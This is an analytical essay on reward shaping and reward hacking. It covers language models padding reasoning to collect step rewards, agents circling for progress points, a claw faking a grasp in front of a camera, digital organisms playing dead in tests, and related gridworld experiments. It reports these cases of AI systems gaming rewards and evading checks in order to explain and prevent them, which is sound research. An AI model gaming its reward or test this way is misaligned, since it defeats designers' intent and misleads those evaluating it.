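A language model learning to solve mathematics problems faces the same difficulty as the rider whose goal is a kilometre away. It writes a long chain of reasoning, and a checker gives it 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Developers often add a process reward model, which scores each step.

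Suppose the learner maximizes the sum of these scores and each step that looks sound earns 0.9. A three-step solution then earns 2.7, and a ten-step one earns 9. The extra steps can restate earlier ones, as long as each looks sound.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure in a seven-billion-parameter model trained using two existing kinds of step reward. The reward climbed quickly while accuracy on test problems fell. The responses became very long, and a measure of repeated phrases rose almost to its maximum.

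Like the rider, the model repeatedly collected reward for activity that brought it no closer to the goal. The comparison is inexact, because a bicycle that completes a lap returns to its starting state, while a language model can't return to an earlier one. The model's state is the question plus everything written so far, and every step makes that text longer. The model can repeat a sentence, but a positive reward cycle in the strict sense is impossible.

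This difference weakens the protection that the potential form gives. If the potential of a text is defined as the total step reward it has earned so far, the reward for the next step always equals the new potential minus the old one. Without discounting, even a reward of 0.9 for each repeated sentence therefore has the potential form. This definition fails for the bicycle, because a rewarded lap returns it to the same state with a higher total, and that state would then need two different potentials.

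For language models, almost all of the protection comes from the rule that the potential must be zero at the end. In the ten-step example, that rule would subtract 9 when the model finished, leaving only the reward for the right answer. The test of a potential-based design for language models is therefore how much added reward the model still has when it stops writing.

### Three ways to stop padding

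The simplest change is to stop adding up the step scores. Yang and colleagues describe PURE, a 2025 method by Cheng and colleagues that values a chain of reasoning by the minimum of its future step rewards. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, their sum is 3.0 and their minimum is 0.4. Ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 12 but leave the minimum at 0.4, so a model can't improve its score by padding, only by fixing its weakest step. The method still depends on the step scores being right. Zhang and colleagues note that PURE's own designers describe it as prone to reward hacking if training doesn't also include a check on the final answer.

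Zhang and colleagues' own method, conditional reward modelling, builds on potentials. Their reward model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to go irreparably wrong, given that all the earlier steps were sound. The probability that the reasoning is still sound after $t$ steps is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr)$$

The potential is $\log S(t)$, where $S(t)$ is the estimated probability that every step so far is right. There is no discounting, so a step with error probability $h(t)$ receives a reward of $\log(1 - h(t))$. If three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, their rewards are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05. The total of −0.38 is the logarithm of 0.684, the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. No step's reward can be above zero, so repeating a step adds nothing if the reward model assigns the repeat an error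 probability of zero, and otherwise lowers the total.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training with different rewards. Only the reward in the last row uses the correct answers to the training problems.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step scored separately | 71.6 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| Steps ranked against one another | 72.0 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
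| Minimum of the step scores (PURE) | 76.0 | 26.6 | 70.0 |
| Conditional reward modelling | 77.8 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| Check on the final answer only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 62.5 |

The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a few answers can change the score dramatically. When Zhang and colleagues combined their reward with the check on final answers, the AIME score dropped from 43.3 to 33.3 per cent, a difference of three problems, while the MATH500 score rose to 80.4. Their reward also didn't lead to the runaway repetition they saw with the first two methods, which is more convincing evidence than the AIME figures.

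Policy invariance can't explain that success. When training doesn't check the final answer, the base reward is zero everywhere, so a true potential would leave the model with nothing to learn. The model learns because it keeps $\log S$ of its finished response as reward, so the supposed hint becomes the whole objective. How well this works depends on how accurately the reward model recognizes wrong solutions.

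*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by testing the model itself. The method cuts the reasoning into segments and makes the model answer immediately, several times, at each cut. The potential at a cut is the share of those answers that are right.

They designed their method partly in response to an earlier one, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses the same measurements differently. At each cut, it gives a bonus equal to the final result (1 for a correct answer) minus the current potential. A model that passes through potentials of 0.5 and 0.8 and then solves the problem receives bonuses of 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.7 in total. If it first slips from 0.5 to 0.2 and then recovers to 0.8 before solving the problem, it receives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, or 1.5 in total. This is closer to the bicycle than repetition is, because the model isn't penalized when its potential falls and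 is rewarded for raising it again. If the bonuses were differences of potentials, both routes would receive a total of 0.5, the rise from 0.5 to 1.

Ai and colleagues looked for this behaviour by counting how often the potential fell from one cut to the next. The count spiked late in training under the earlier method but declined steadily under SHAPE. They interpreted the spikes as deliberate detours, but unstable training could also have caused them. In their review of earlier methods, they describe the same bonus as "not hackable".

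SHAPE rewards the change in potential, but the discount factor in the added reward shrinks from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. If the model writes a very long segment while its potential stays at 0.8, the added reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8, or −0.08 before weighting. If its potential stays at 0, the added reward is zero. SHAPE therefore penalizes length most when the model could already answer, and not at all when it is still unable to.

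Ai and colleagues deliberately gave up policy invariance because the base reward ignores the length of answers, and they wanted the model to take it into account. They instead proved a weaker property, that any correct solution earns more total reward than any incorrect one as long as the added reward has a weight below one half. They used a weight of 0.3.

Across three models, SHAPE raised average accuracy by about three percentage points compared with training on final answers alone. The smallest gain was from 52.1 to 54.7 per cent, while the average response shrank from 6,111 to 4,165 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). SHAPE also changes how credit is divided among tokens, so the potentials may not account for all of the improvement. When Ai and colleagues let the discount fall as low as 0.7, responses became much shorter, but performance collapsed because the model avoided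 the penalty by cutting its reasoning short. Because their method gave up invariance, they had to find the right strength for the hint by experiment.

### Claimed invariance and extra safeguards

In another paper, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim invariance but also take precautions that a reader of the theorem might not expect. They wanted a language model to try more varied solutions. For each problem, the model writes eight responses. Each gets 1 if its answer is right, plus a bonus for differing from the other seven. One version of the bonus measures how few phrases the responses share, and another counts the formulas that appear in only one of them.

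Hu and colleagues treat this diversity score as a potential and present a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They warn that the model may still over-exploit the bonus, because diversity is much easier to achieve than a right answer to a hard problem. So they cap the bonus, reduce its weight as training goes on, and give it only for correct responses.

The last precaution proved essential. When all responses, or only wrong ones, received the bonus, responses grew much longer and test performance dropped sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor.

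This bonus doesn't have policy invariance, so its results aren't evidence that policy invariance offers little protection during training. In Hu and colleagues' derivation, the added rewards for a complete response sum to its final diversity score, discounted for length. The model keeps this total because the potential is not zero at the end. Their proof follows the usual steps but doesn't deal with the final state, which is the gap Grześ identified in 2017.

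The bonus can change which policy ranks higher. When diversity is weighted at 0.1, a policy that is right 95 per cent of the time with a diversity of 0.2 earns 0.97, while one that is right 93 per cent of the time with a diversity of 0.6 earns 0.99. A bonus based on a true potential would have kept the more accurate policy ahead.

Hu and colleagues also could not have fixed this by setting the final potential to zero. Their training method uses only the total reward for each response, and the bonuses in every response would then sum to zero and have no effect. In this setup, an added reward can influence training only if it breaks the theorem's condition.

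The training method also explains why such a small bonus could do so much damage. It subtracts the average reward of the eight responses from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and half have a diversity of 0.4 and half 0.6, their rewards are 0.04 and 0.06. Scaling turns these into −1 and +1. Without any bonus, four wrong answers and four right ones would also become −1 and +1. On problems that the model can't yet solve, diversity therefore counts as much as correctness does on other problems. Giving the bonus only to correct responses removes this effect, because eight wrong answers then all get a reward of zero.

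With the safeguards in place, the two versions of the bonus averaged 42.3 and 43.0 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7 for similar training without it. But the paper's proof assumes the version that failed, in which the bonus has a constant weight and applies to every response, right or wrong.

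## What a potential cannot correct

Treating the circling bicycle as a shaping error assumes that the base reward was right, which it was in that case. If a base reward ranks the wrong behaviour first, adding potential-based shaping leaves that behaviour ranked first.

### Why a wrong ranking survives

Along a path from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the potentials of the states in between cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* sets out, shaping therefore changes the base return $G$ to

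$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term with $s_T$ vanishes under the theorem's conditions, which require discounting and a bounded potential in a task that never ends, or a potential of zero at every final state in a task that ends. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot affect because it does not choose where it starts.

Now let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$, averaged over chance events and over the possible starting states. With shaping it becomes

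$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The subtracted term does not depend on the policy. If half of all rides start in a state with potential 2 and half in a state with potential 6, every policy loses 4 on average, whether it heads for the goal, circles or falls over. For any two policies, therefore,

$$J'(\pi_1) - J'(\pi_2) = J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)$$

Shaping therefore preserves the order of all policies, not just the set of optimal ones, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes. If the base reward puts a bad policy ahead of a good one by 10, the bad policy will still be ahead by 10 under any potential that meets the conditions.

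The converse also holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if a change to the reward shifts the returns of all paths from a given state by the same amount, the change must have the potential form. Potential-based rewards are thus exactly the added rewards that leave the difference in return between any two paths with the same start unchanged. An added reward that corrects a wrong ranking of two such paths has to change that difference, so it can't be potential-based.

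*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reaches a related result about inferring a reward function from a person's preferences. Suppose a person makes unlimited comparisons between complete rides, and between gambles on rides, and always prefers the higher expected return. An observer could use the answers to work out the person's reward function except for its scale, the reward for steps that can never happen, and any potential that is equal across the starting states. Such a potential does not affect which rides the person prefers. If a designer's ranking of complete rides differs from the ranking the base reward gives, adding a potential of this kind cannot correct the difference.

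Revising the potential during training doesn't help either. Bahrpeyma reviews methods that do this using the agent's own experience, human feedback or the output of a language model. Devlin and Kudenko proved a theorem in 2012 for the case where each step uses the current version of the potential for the state the agent leaves and the next version for the state it enters. The potentials still cancel in pairs, so the only change to each return is that the first version's potential at the starting state is subtracted from it. A designer can therefore put a lot of information about the intended behaviour into a potential without changing the ranking of policies.

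### Two exits

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a door on each side. Each door leads to a room with its own exit, and the agent can't turn back. The designer wants the agent to leave through the left room, but by mistake the base reward is 0 for leaving that way and 100 for leaving through the right room.

The designer then adds a potential that increases toward the left room: 0 in the right room, 500 in the hall and 1,000 in the left room. Both exits have a potential of zero, as the theorem requires. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows.

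| Step or route | Base reward | Change in potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to left room | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Left room to intended exit | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Whole left route | 0 | −500 | −500 |
| Hall to right room | 0 | −500 | −500 |
| Right room to paid exit | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Whole right route | 100 | −500 | −400 |

Both routes lose the hall's potential of 500, so the rewarded exit is still better by 100. Potentials a thousand times larger would leave the same gap. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is 99 with or without the potential, because the reward of 100 comes one step later.

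The potential does affect early training. Suppose a learner starts with all its estimates at 0, always chooses the door with the higher estimate, and replaces each estimate with the latest result. Its first trip through the left door raises its estimate for that door to 500, so it goes left again. By then its estimate for the left room includes the loss of 1,000 on leaving, so the second trip lowers its estimate for the left door to −500. It then tries the right door, and within a few more trips that door's estimate settles at −400. From then on, the learner always goes right.

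A more pessimistic potential can hide the mistake for longer. If the right room has a potential of −1,000, the first step into it gives a reward of −1,500. A learner that never explores will not go back and discover that the next step gives 1,100. It will keep using the intended exit, and the designer may conclude that the base reward was fine. But a single random return to the right room raises the estimate for that door to −400, and the learner switches to it permanently. A potential can therefore keep only a poorly exploring agent away from an error in the base reward.

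To make the intended exit optimal, the designer has to set its reward above 100 or lower the reward for the other exit. Giving the intended exit a potential of 200 would also work, since the left route would then total −300, but only because it breaks the condition on final states, which in effect adds a base reward for that exit.

Some designers break this condition on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks whose only base reward is for reaching a goal. If final states have zero potential, every failed attempt has the same return, whether the agent nearly reached the goal or went nowhere. The paper's method keeps the final potentials so that a near miss scores better, even though this may change the optimal policy.

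### A cleaning robot with a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that combined a potential with a deliberately wrong base reward. Osei trained a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares, with dirt on four and a bin on another. The robot can move, vacuum up dirt, or cover dirt with a rug. It holds one load at a time and has to empty it into the bin before picking up another.

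The true objective was the number of loads delivered to the bin, but the robot's base reward was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real objective. The proxy was the number of squares that looked clean to a cheap sensor, and the robot earned the change in that number at each step. Covering dirt earned 1, the same as vacuuming it up, and taking the dirt to the bin earned nothing more.

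Osei first checked the gap between the two measures using hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered all the dirt had an average final proxy score of 24.0 and delivered nothing. A policy that cleaned as intended scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads. The proxy scores are almost equal, and discounting should favour covering, which is quicker because the robot never has to visit the bin.

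The potential was there to make exploration easier. It rose as the robot got closer to the nearest dirt or, if the robot was holding some, to the bin. For a robot that had just vacuumed up a load, it therefore pointed along the honest route. After 500 training episodes of 40 steps each, the final policy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective. It covered two squares and delivered nothing. (A score of 23 is less impressive than it sounds. An untouched grid already scores 20, and the maximum is 24 because the bin doesn't count.)

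We would expect this from the constant shift, although Osei does not state whether the potential was zero when time ran out. If it wasn't, the leftover potential was small. It would be about 0.2 after discounting for a robot eight squares from its target, compared with a reward of 1 for each covered square.

Osei then added a penalty of 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and a penalty of 2 if it was still holding a load at the last step. Covering a square now gave a net reward of −1. The new policy covered nothing, delivered two of the four loads, and again scored 23 on the proxy.

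An identity in the paper explains why such a term can succeed where a potential can't. The robot covers each load it deals with, delivers it, or still has it when time runs out. In all three cases the proxy total $P$ goes up by 1. Only a delivery adds 1 to the true total $T$, and only the other two outcomes add 1 to the count of costs $C$. Therefore

$$P = T + C \qquad\text{and}\qquad P - 2C = T - C$$

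Apart from discounting and the potential, the repaired robot's training reward was its deliveries minus its failures to deliver. Osei correctly emphasizes that the robot never trained on the true reward, but the penalty term supplied the same information. The repair replaced a wrong base reward with a much better one, and to write it the designer had to know both ways the robot could exploit the reward.

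The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single author and a single layout, and the two robots weren't trained equally. The repaired robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. It also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, ordinary experience overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unrepaired one, so the cost term alone may not have been enough.

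Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Osei describes the repaired policy as free of abandoned loads but gives its cost as 1, and since it covered nothing, it must have finished still holding dirt. The discount factor of 0.95 may partly explain this, because a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away counts for less than the immediate reward of 1 for vacuuming. For the unrepaired robot, Osei reports a proxy gain of 2, which would raise the score from 20 to 22, not 23.

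Osei built the gap between sensor and floor into the environment, so a term that closed it was easy to write. But designers often can't write down what they want. One response is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of the agent's behaviour and a model learns to predict their choices. The agent then trains on the model's predictions. Bahrpeyma points out that potential-based shaping assumes that the task reward is known and correct, whereas here the learned model is the only reward. The theorem can't guarantee that training preserves an objective nobody has written down.

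*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2017 case in which people judged from a single camera view whether a simulated claw was holding an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only seemed to be holding it. If the designers had added a potential to the reward learned from those judgements, the trick would have earned just as much reward relative to other behaviour. The designers instead added visual cues that helped people judge depth, which improved the base reward.

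### The boat in the lagoon

The cleaning robot's base reward was clearly at fault, but the fault is harder to locate in CoastRunners, the best-known case similar to the circling bicycle. CoastRunners is a video game, and most people understand its aim as finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei describe what happened when they trained an agent on the score.

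The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

OpenAI presented this as a misspecified reward. The company had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. In its post, it suggested that agents could learn from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games in which the goal is to finish. All of these would change the objective rather than the form of an added reward.

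Four years later, DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave a different account. It describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy to going in circles, and notes that shaping rewards can do this if they are not potential-based. On this account, the boat's reward has the same defect as the bicycle's.

Both descriptions fit the facts because the agent receives only a total reward, which can be split in more than one way. If the score is the base reward, there is no added reward to repair. Circling earns more than finishing, and adding any potential would not change the margin. If the base reward is for finishing, the points for targets are an added reward of the wrong form, because the boat can collect points from the same target every time it reappears. A potential that rises along the course would guide the boat without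 rewarding it for circling.

The second split is harder to make, because OpenAI trained the agent on the score and describes no separate reward for finishing. If the designers had only replaced the points with a potential, every policy would have had the same return from a given start, and the agent would have had no reason to race. DeepMind's diagnosis leads to a repair only if someone first writes a reward for finishing, and the lack of one is the misspecification OpenAI complained about. Randløv and Alstrøm had already written an arrival reward for the bicycle, so the split between task and hint was part of their experiment, whereas for the boat it is a later interpretation.

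StarCraft II provides a clearer case. Dharna and colleagues describe agents learning to fight battles in the game, where the designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units can regenerate their shields, so the agents let these units live, waited for the shields to recover, and damaged them again. Winning the battle is easy to write as a base reward, but the added reward counted each fall in the enemy's shields without subtracting anything when they recovered. A potential that went down as the enemy's health and shields went up would have cancelled the gain from repeating this cycle.

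### A race without a finish

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Leike and colleagues, includes a simplified version of CoastRunners to illustrate a misspecified reward. They also remark that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-shaped, but the example shows that the lack of a potential can't be the whole fault.

The boat should keep sailing clockwise around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows. It earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and each step costs 1. One lap takes eight steps and gives 12 − 8 = 4. Stepping off one arrow square and back onto it four times also takes eight steps and gives 4, so the reward favours neither the lap nor the cheat.

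Suppose the designer replaces the 3 points with a difference of potentials between squares. Moving back and forth then earns no net reward, but neither does a lap, because it ends on the square where it began. The intended behaviour in this environment is itself a loop, so any reward that makes it worthwhile must add up to a positive total over a lap, which no potential assigned to the squares can do. Leike and colleagues judge the boat by a hidden measure, clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement. This measure gives zero for moving back and forth, but it isn't potential-based, because it gives a positive total for a clockwise lap.

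*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a version of this environment and reports that an agent trained only on the reward for arrow squares discovers the exploit by itself. The exploit's true return is zero. A lap earns just as much training reward, so the agent probably finds the exploit because two alternating moves are easier to learn than a route round the ring.

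### The brick that the arm turned over

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on another. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. They use this as an example of a wrongly specified outcome, whereas the boat is their example of bad shaping. They say a better specification would also require the red brick to be the right way up and in line with the brick beneath it.

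In the original experiment, reported in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues used a base reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing from it on the full task, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate stages, including 0.25 for a grasp, which they detected by checking that the brick was at least three centimetres above the table. One version they tried while designing these rewards measured the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm flipped it.

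Going by the two sources, DeepMind's labels are therefore almost reversed. The boat trained on its score alone, while the faulty reward for the arm was a hint added to a sound base reward. If the faulty version used the published weights, flipping the brick was not the best policy. An arm that held a flipped brick for all 150 steps of an episode would collect 37.5, while policies that stacked reliably collected more than 100. As with the bicycle, the agent probably settled into an easy behavior that the hint rewarded.

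A potential would have removed the lasting reward for flipping. The arm would have gained 0.25 once for raising the measured point and lost it by the end of the episode. The measurement error would still have made a flipped brick look like progress, so the arm might still have flipped the brick for a time early in training.

The table sorts five cases by whether a potential would have helped. The boat and the arm appear twice because the answer depends on the choice of base reward.

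| Case | Reward counted as the base | What rewarded the unwanted behaviour | Would a potential have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Arriving without a fall | Added reward for progress | Yes |
| Soccer robot | Success at soccer | Added reward for touching the ball | Yes |
| Boat, as OpenAI described it | The game score | The base reward | No |
| Boat, as DeepMind described it | Finishing the race | Points for targets | Yes, once someone writes a reward for finishing |
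| Lego arm, in the original experiment | Stacked bricks | Added reward for a grasp | Yes, though the hint could still mislead early training |
| Lego arm, as DeepMind described it | Height of the brick's bottom face | The base reward | No |
| Cleaning robot | Squares that look clean | The base reward | No, and it had one |

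## How alignment researchers took up the case

Researchers working on reward shaping knew why the bicycle circled and how to fix it. Alignment researchers encountered the case as one of many examples of systems doing something their designers didn't want, and most of the other examples had different causes.

### Reward hacking becomes a research problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed five research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. Much of the earlier public discussion had been about superintelligent machines, and they wanted problems that researchers could study in existing AI systems. One of the five was reward hacking, where the written objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but defeats its purpose.

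"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it can make new ones to clean up.

The reward for the robot that makes messes has the same fault as the bicycle's. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each mess it clears and loses nothing for making one. After it spills something and wipes it up, the office is as it was and the robot has gained 1 point, so this is a positive reward cycle. Subtracting 1 point for each new mess would remove the gain. A similar penalty would not stop the robot that closes its eyes, because even if it loses 1 point for every mess that comes into view, it still gains by closing its eyes once and keeping them closed.

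Amodei and colleagues don't draw this distinction. Their 170 references include neither the bicycle paper nor the 1999 theorem, but do include a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, two of the theorem's three authors, on inferring rewards from behaviour.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers an objection close to the shaping reading, that cases of reward hacking may have little in common and each may show only that a particular designer chose a bad objective. It answers that bad objectives have general causes, and describes six. The bicycle fits best under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking success once someone optimizes it. Progress towards a goal usually accompanies reaching it, but a rider can earn reward for progress on every lap of a circle without ever arriving.

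The 1999 theorem fits neither the objection nor the answer well. It goes beyond advice to choose rewards carefully, because it covers every added reward of a certain form, and it solves the problem for rewards of that form.

None of the ten approaches that Amodei and colleagues suggest uses potentials, but one of them, capping the reward, might have helped with the bicycle. They warn that the cap may have to apply to the total reward, not to the reward at each step, and the bicycle shows why. A metre of progress towards the goal brings no more reward on a circle than on a straight road, so a cap on each step would make no difference. If the designers had stopped rewarding progress after 1,000 metres, a rider on a circle with a radius of 20 metres, gaining 40 metres per lap, would have reached the limit in 25 laps.

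"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that reward hacking appears in so many fields that it may be "a deep and general problem", but it gives few real examples. The first is an electronic circuit designed by a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection. The circuit was supposed to keep time, but it became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The paper also mentions feedback loops in online advertising and agents that win video games by exploiting glitches.

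They concede that in simple systems the problem may not arise, or that developers can correct it during development without much harm. They expect it to get worse as rewards become more complicated and agents act over longer timescales. The four-state loop supports the point about timescales for the bicycle's kind of fault, because its bonus misled only far-sighted agents.

### The bicycle among evolved creatures and software bugs

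In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, who was later first author of DeepMind's post on the boat race, published a list of real cases of specification gaming and invited readers to send in more. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list with cases up to 2021, has 62 entries and defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

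The entries are in alphabetical order, so the bicycle comes between an aircraft and a block. In the aircraft entry, a program evolved to land planes created forces so large that they overflowed in the simulator and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score. In the block entry, a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a particular place on a table moved the table instead.

About 25 of the 62 cases come from evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning, and at least 15 exploit errors in a simulator or a game. Simulated creatures bred for speed grew very tall and fell over. A program for repairing software had to make a sorting routine produce sorted output, and it made the routine return an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another test, it had to match a file of correct answers, and it deleted the file and produced nothing.

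The bicycle and the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball support a narrow conclusion, that a reward for progress is dangerous if nothing offsets it when the agent loses that progress. The sorting routine and the falling creatures had no shaping reward, so shaping cannot explain their failures. But in all of these cases, a search process tried many options and kept whatever scored well on a criterion someone wrote down. As part of this larger group, the bicycle is one piece of evidence for a claim about optimization in general.

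This process leaves out the repair. Only the bicycle and soccer robot entries mention reward shaping, and the soccer entry describes only the failure, although it cites the paper that contains the 1999 theorem.

A long list of cases also weakens the common reply that the designer should have closed the loophole. That reply is plausible for a single case, since each loophole looks obvious afterwards, but it is harder to believe that dozens of designers were all careless in unrelated ways. The bicycle adds little to this argument, because in its case the reply is correct and backed by a proof.

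Some entries resemble the circling bicycle but have a different cause. In the game Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over. In Q\*bert, an evolved player learned to lure an opponent off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, and it repeated this forever. Both agents repeated a profitable loop, but the points came from the game's own score, so a potential would not help, just as it would not help the boat trained on its score.

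The list can't show how common such failures are, because people submit only rewards that failed. The bicycle also fits the definition less well than the other entries do. The evolved aircraft program got a perfect score, and the boat in CoastRunners scored more than it could have by finishing the race. The circling rider had probably just settled into an easy way to earn reward, rather than found the best way to satisfy a faulty specification.

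### Both readings in one conversation

In episode *#92* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Robert Wiblin interviewed Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* had recently introduced alignment to a wide audience. Wiblin asked how reinforcement learning can go wrong, and Christian told the story of the bicycle.

In Christian's account, the designers offer 100 points for reaching the goal and extra points for progress toward it. They leave the program to train and return to find it riding in circles, which is easier than learning to ride in a straight line.

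Wiblin suggests that the "narrow issue" is that the agent didn't lose points symmetrically when it moved away. He supposes that someone could fix that, but says another problem appears after each fix, so it is hard to write a reward that rules out hacking completely. Christian agrees with both points and calls the repeated fixing a "game of whack-a-mole".

Up to this point, Christian's account gives the shaping reading and then the alignment reading. But he then returns to the 1990s theory on changing a reward without changing the optimal policy, and presents the symmetric penalty as an example. Soon afterwards he reports that Stuart Russell, who helped develop that theory, thinks people should stop designing rewards by hand because they can't predict the loopholes. Christian generally agrees.

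Neither speaker treats the two readings as rivals, and both can be true. The symmetric penalty fixes the bicycle's reward, and other rewards go wrong in other ways. But Randløv and Alstrøm reported one faulty reward and then a solved task, not a series of fixes. Whack-a-mole also poorly describes what the theorem does for this experiment, because a potential removes the gain from every loop at once, including loops the designer hasn't thought of.

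Krakovna's list has a better example of whack-a-mole. A researcher wanted to stop digital organisms, small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the new organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" in it. When the researcher randomised the test's inputs to prevent this, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that speed up copying only some of the time, so some passed the test and went on copying quickly outside it. Each fix was reasonable but still allowed organisms to copy faster outside the test than in it.

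Christian sums up the theory as a rule that designers should reward states of the environment, not the agent's actions. He illustrates it with a story about his friend and co-author Tom Griffiths, who praised his young daughter for sweeping some rubbish off the floor with a toy brush and pan. She tipped it back onto the floor to sweep it up again for more praise. She had found the same loop as the robot that makes messes. Christian advises praising the clean floor rather than the sweeping.

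That rule is slightly too simple. Suppose Griffiths praises the clean floor each time his daughter finishes, and says nothing when she tips the rubbish out. She can still earn praise by repeating the loop. The theorem requires the reward to follow the change in the state in both directions, so that tipping the rubbish out loses her as much reward as sweeping it up earns. A bicycle designer who followed the rule literally might reward the rider at every step for being close to the goal, which is a state. But if reaching the goal ends the ride, the rider may collect more reward by staying nearby and never arriving.

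### How the story changed

Cautionary tales in machine learning tend to change as people repeat them. In a famous one, a neural network seems to recognise tanks but has instead learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. That story has so many conflicting versions that it is probably a legend. The bicycle story has a published source, so readers can check which details have changed.

| Account | Where the bicycle circled | Missing penalty | Reward for arriving | Circles were easy or stable |
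|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randløv and Alstrøm | Around the starting point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | Around the goal | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Christian, in the interview | Not stated | Yes, supplied by Wiblin | Yes, 100 points | Yes |
| Forbes and colleagues | In small circles, earning reward for moving near the goal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

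Moving the circle from the starting point to the goal looks like a harmless slip, but it affects whether the story makes sense. Suppose the rider follows a circle of radius $r$ whose centre is a distance $d$ from the goal. The progress it can collect on each lap is the difference between its greatest and its smallest distance from the goal:

$$2\min(d, r)$$

A rider circling with a radius of 20 metres gets 40 metres closer to the goal during part of each lap if the goal is a kilometre away, but only 10 metres closer if the circle's centre is 5 metres from the goal. If the circle is centred exactly on the goal, the rider never gets any closer, so a reward for progress could not have sustained the behaviour. The list's general lesson still holds, because its entry also records that there was no penalty for moving away. But a reader who took the location literally would have trouble working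 out why the agent circled.

Forbes and colleagues call the circles small, while the original radius was 20 to 50 metres. The size matters less, because when the goal is far away, the reward per metre ridden is the same on a small circle as on a large one.

Forbes and colleagues also write that the bicycle could obtain "infinite reward". That would be true of an agent that circled forever and didn't discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 100. If the reward for circling were infinite, no reward for arriving could exceed it and circling would be optimal, so the claim makes a habit the rider picked up during training look like a perfect exploit.

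Christian writes that the agent rode in circles "as quickly as possible", which cannot be right, because none of its nine actions changed its speed of about 10 kilometres an hour. The phrase makes the agent seem to pursue points more aggressively than it could have. He also writes that the researchers returned after a long weekend. The original passage reporting the circles doesn't mention this, but it makes no difference to the argument.

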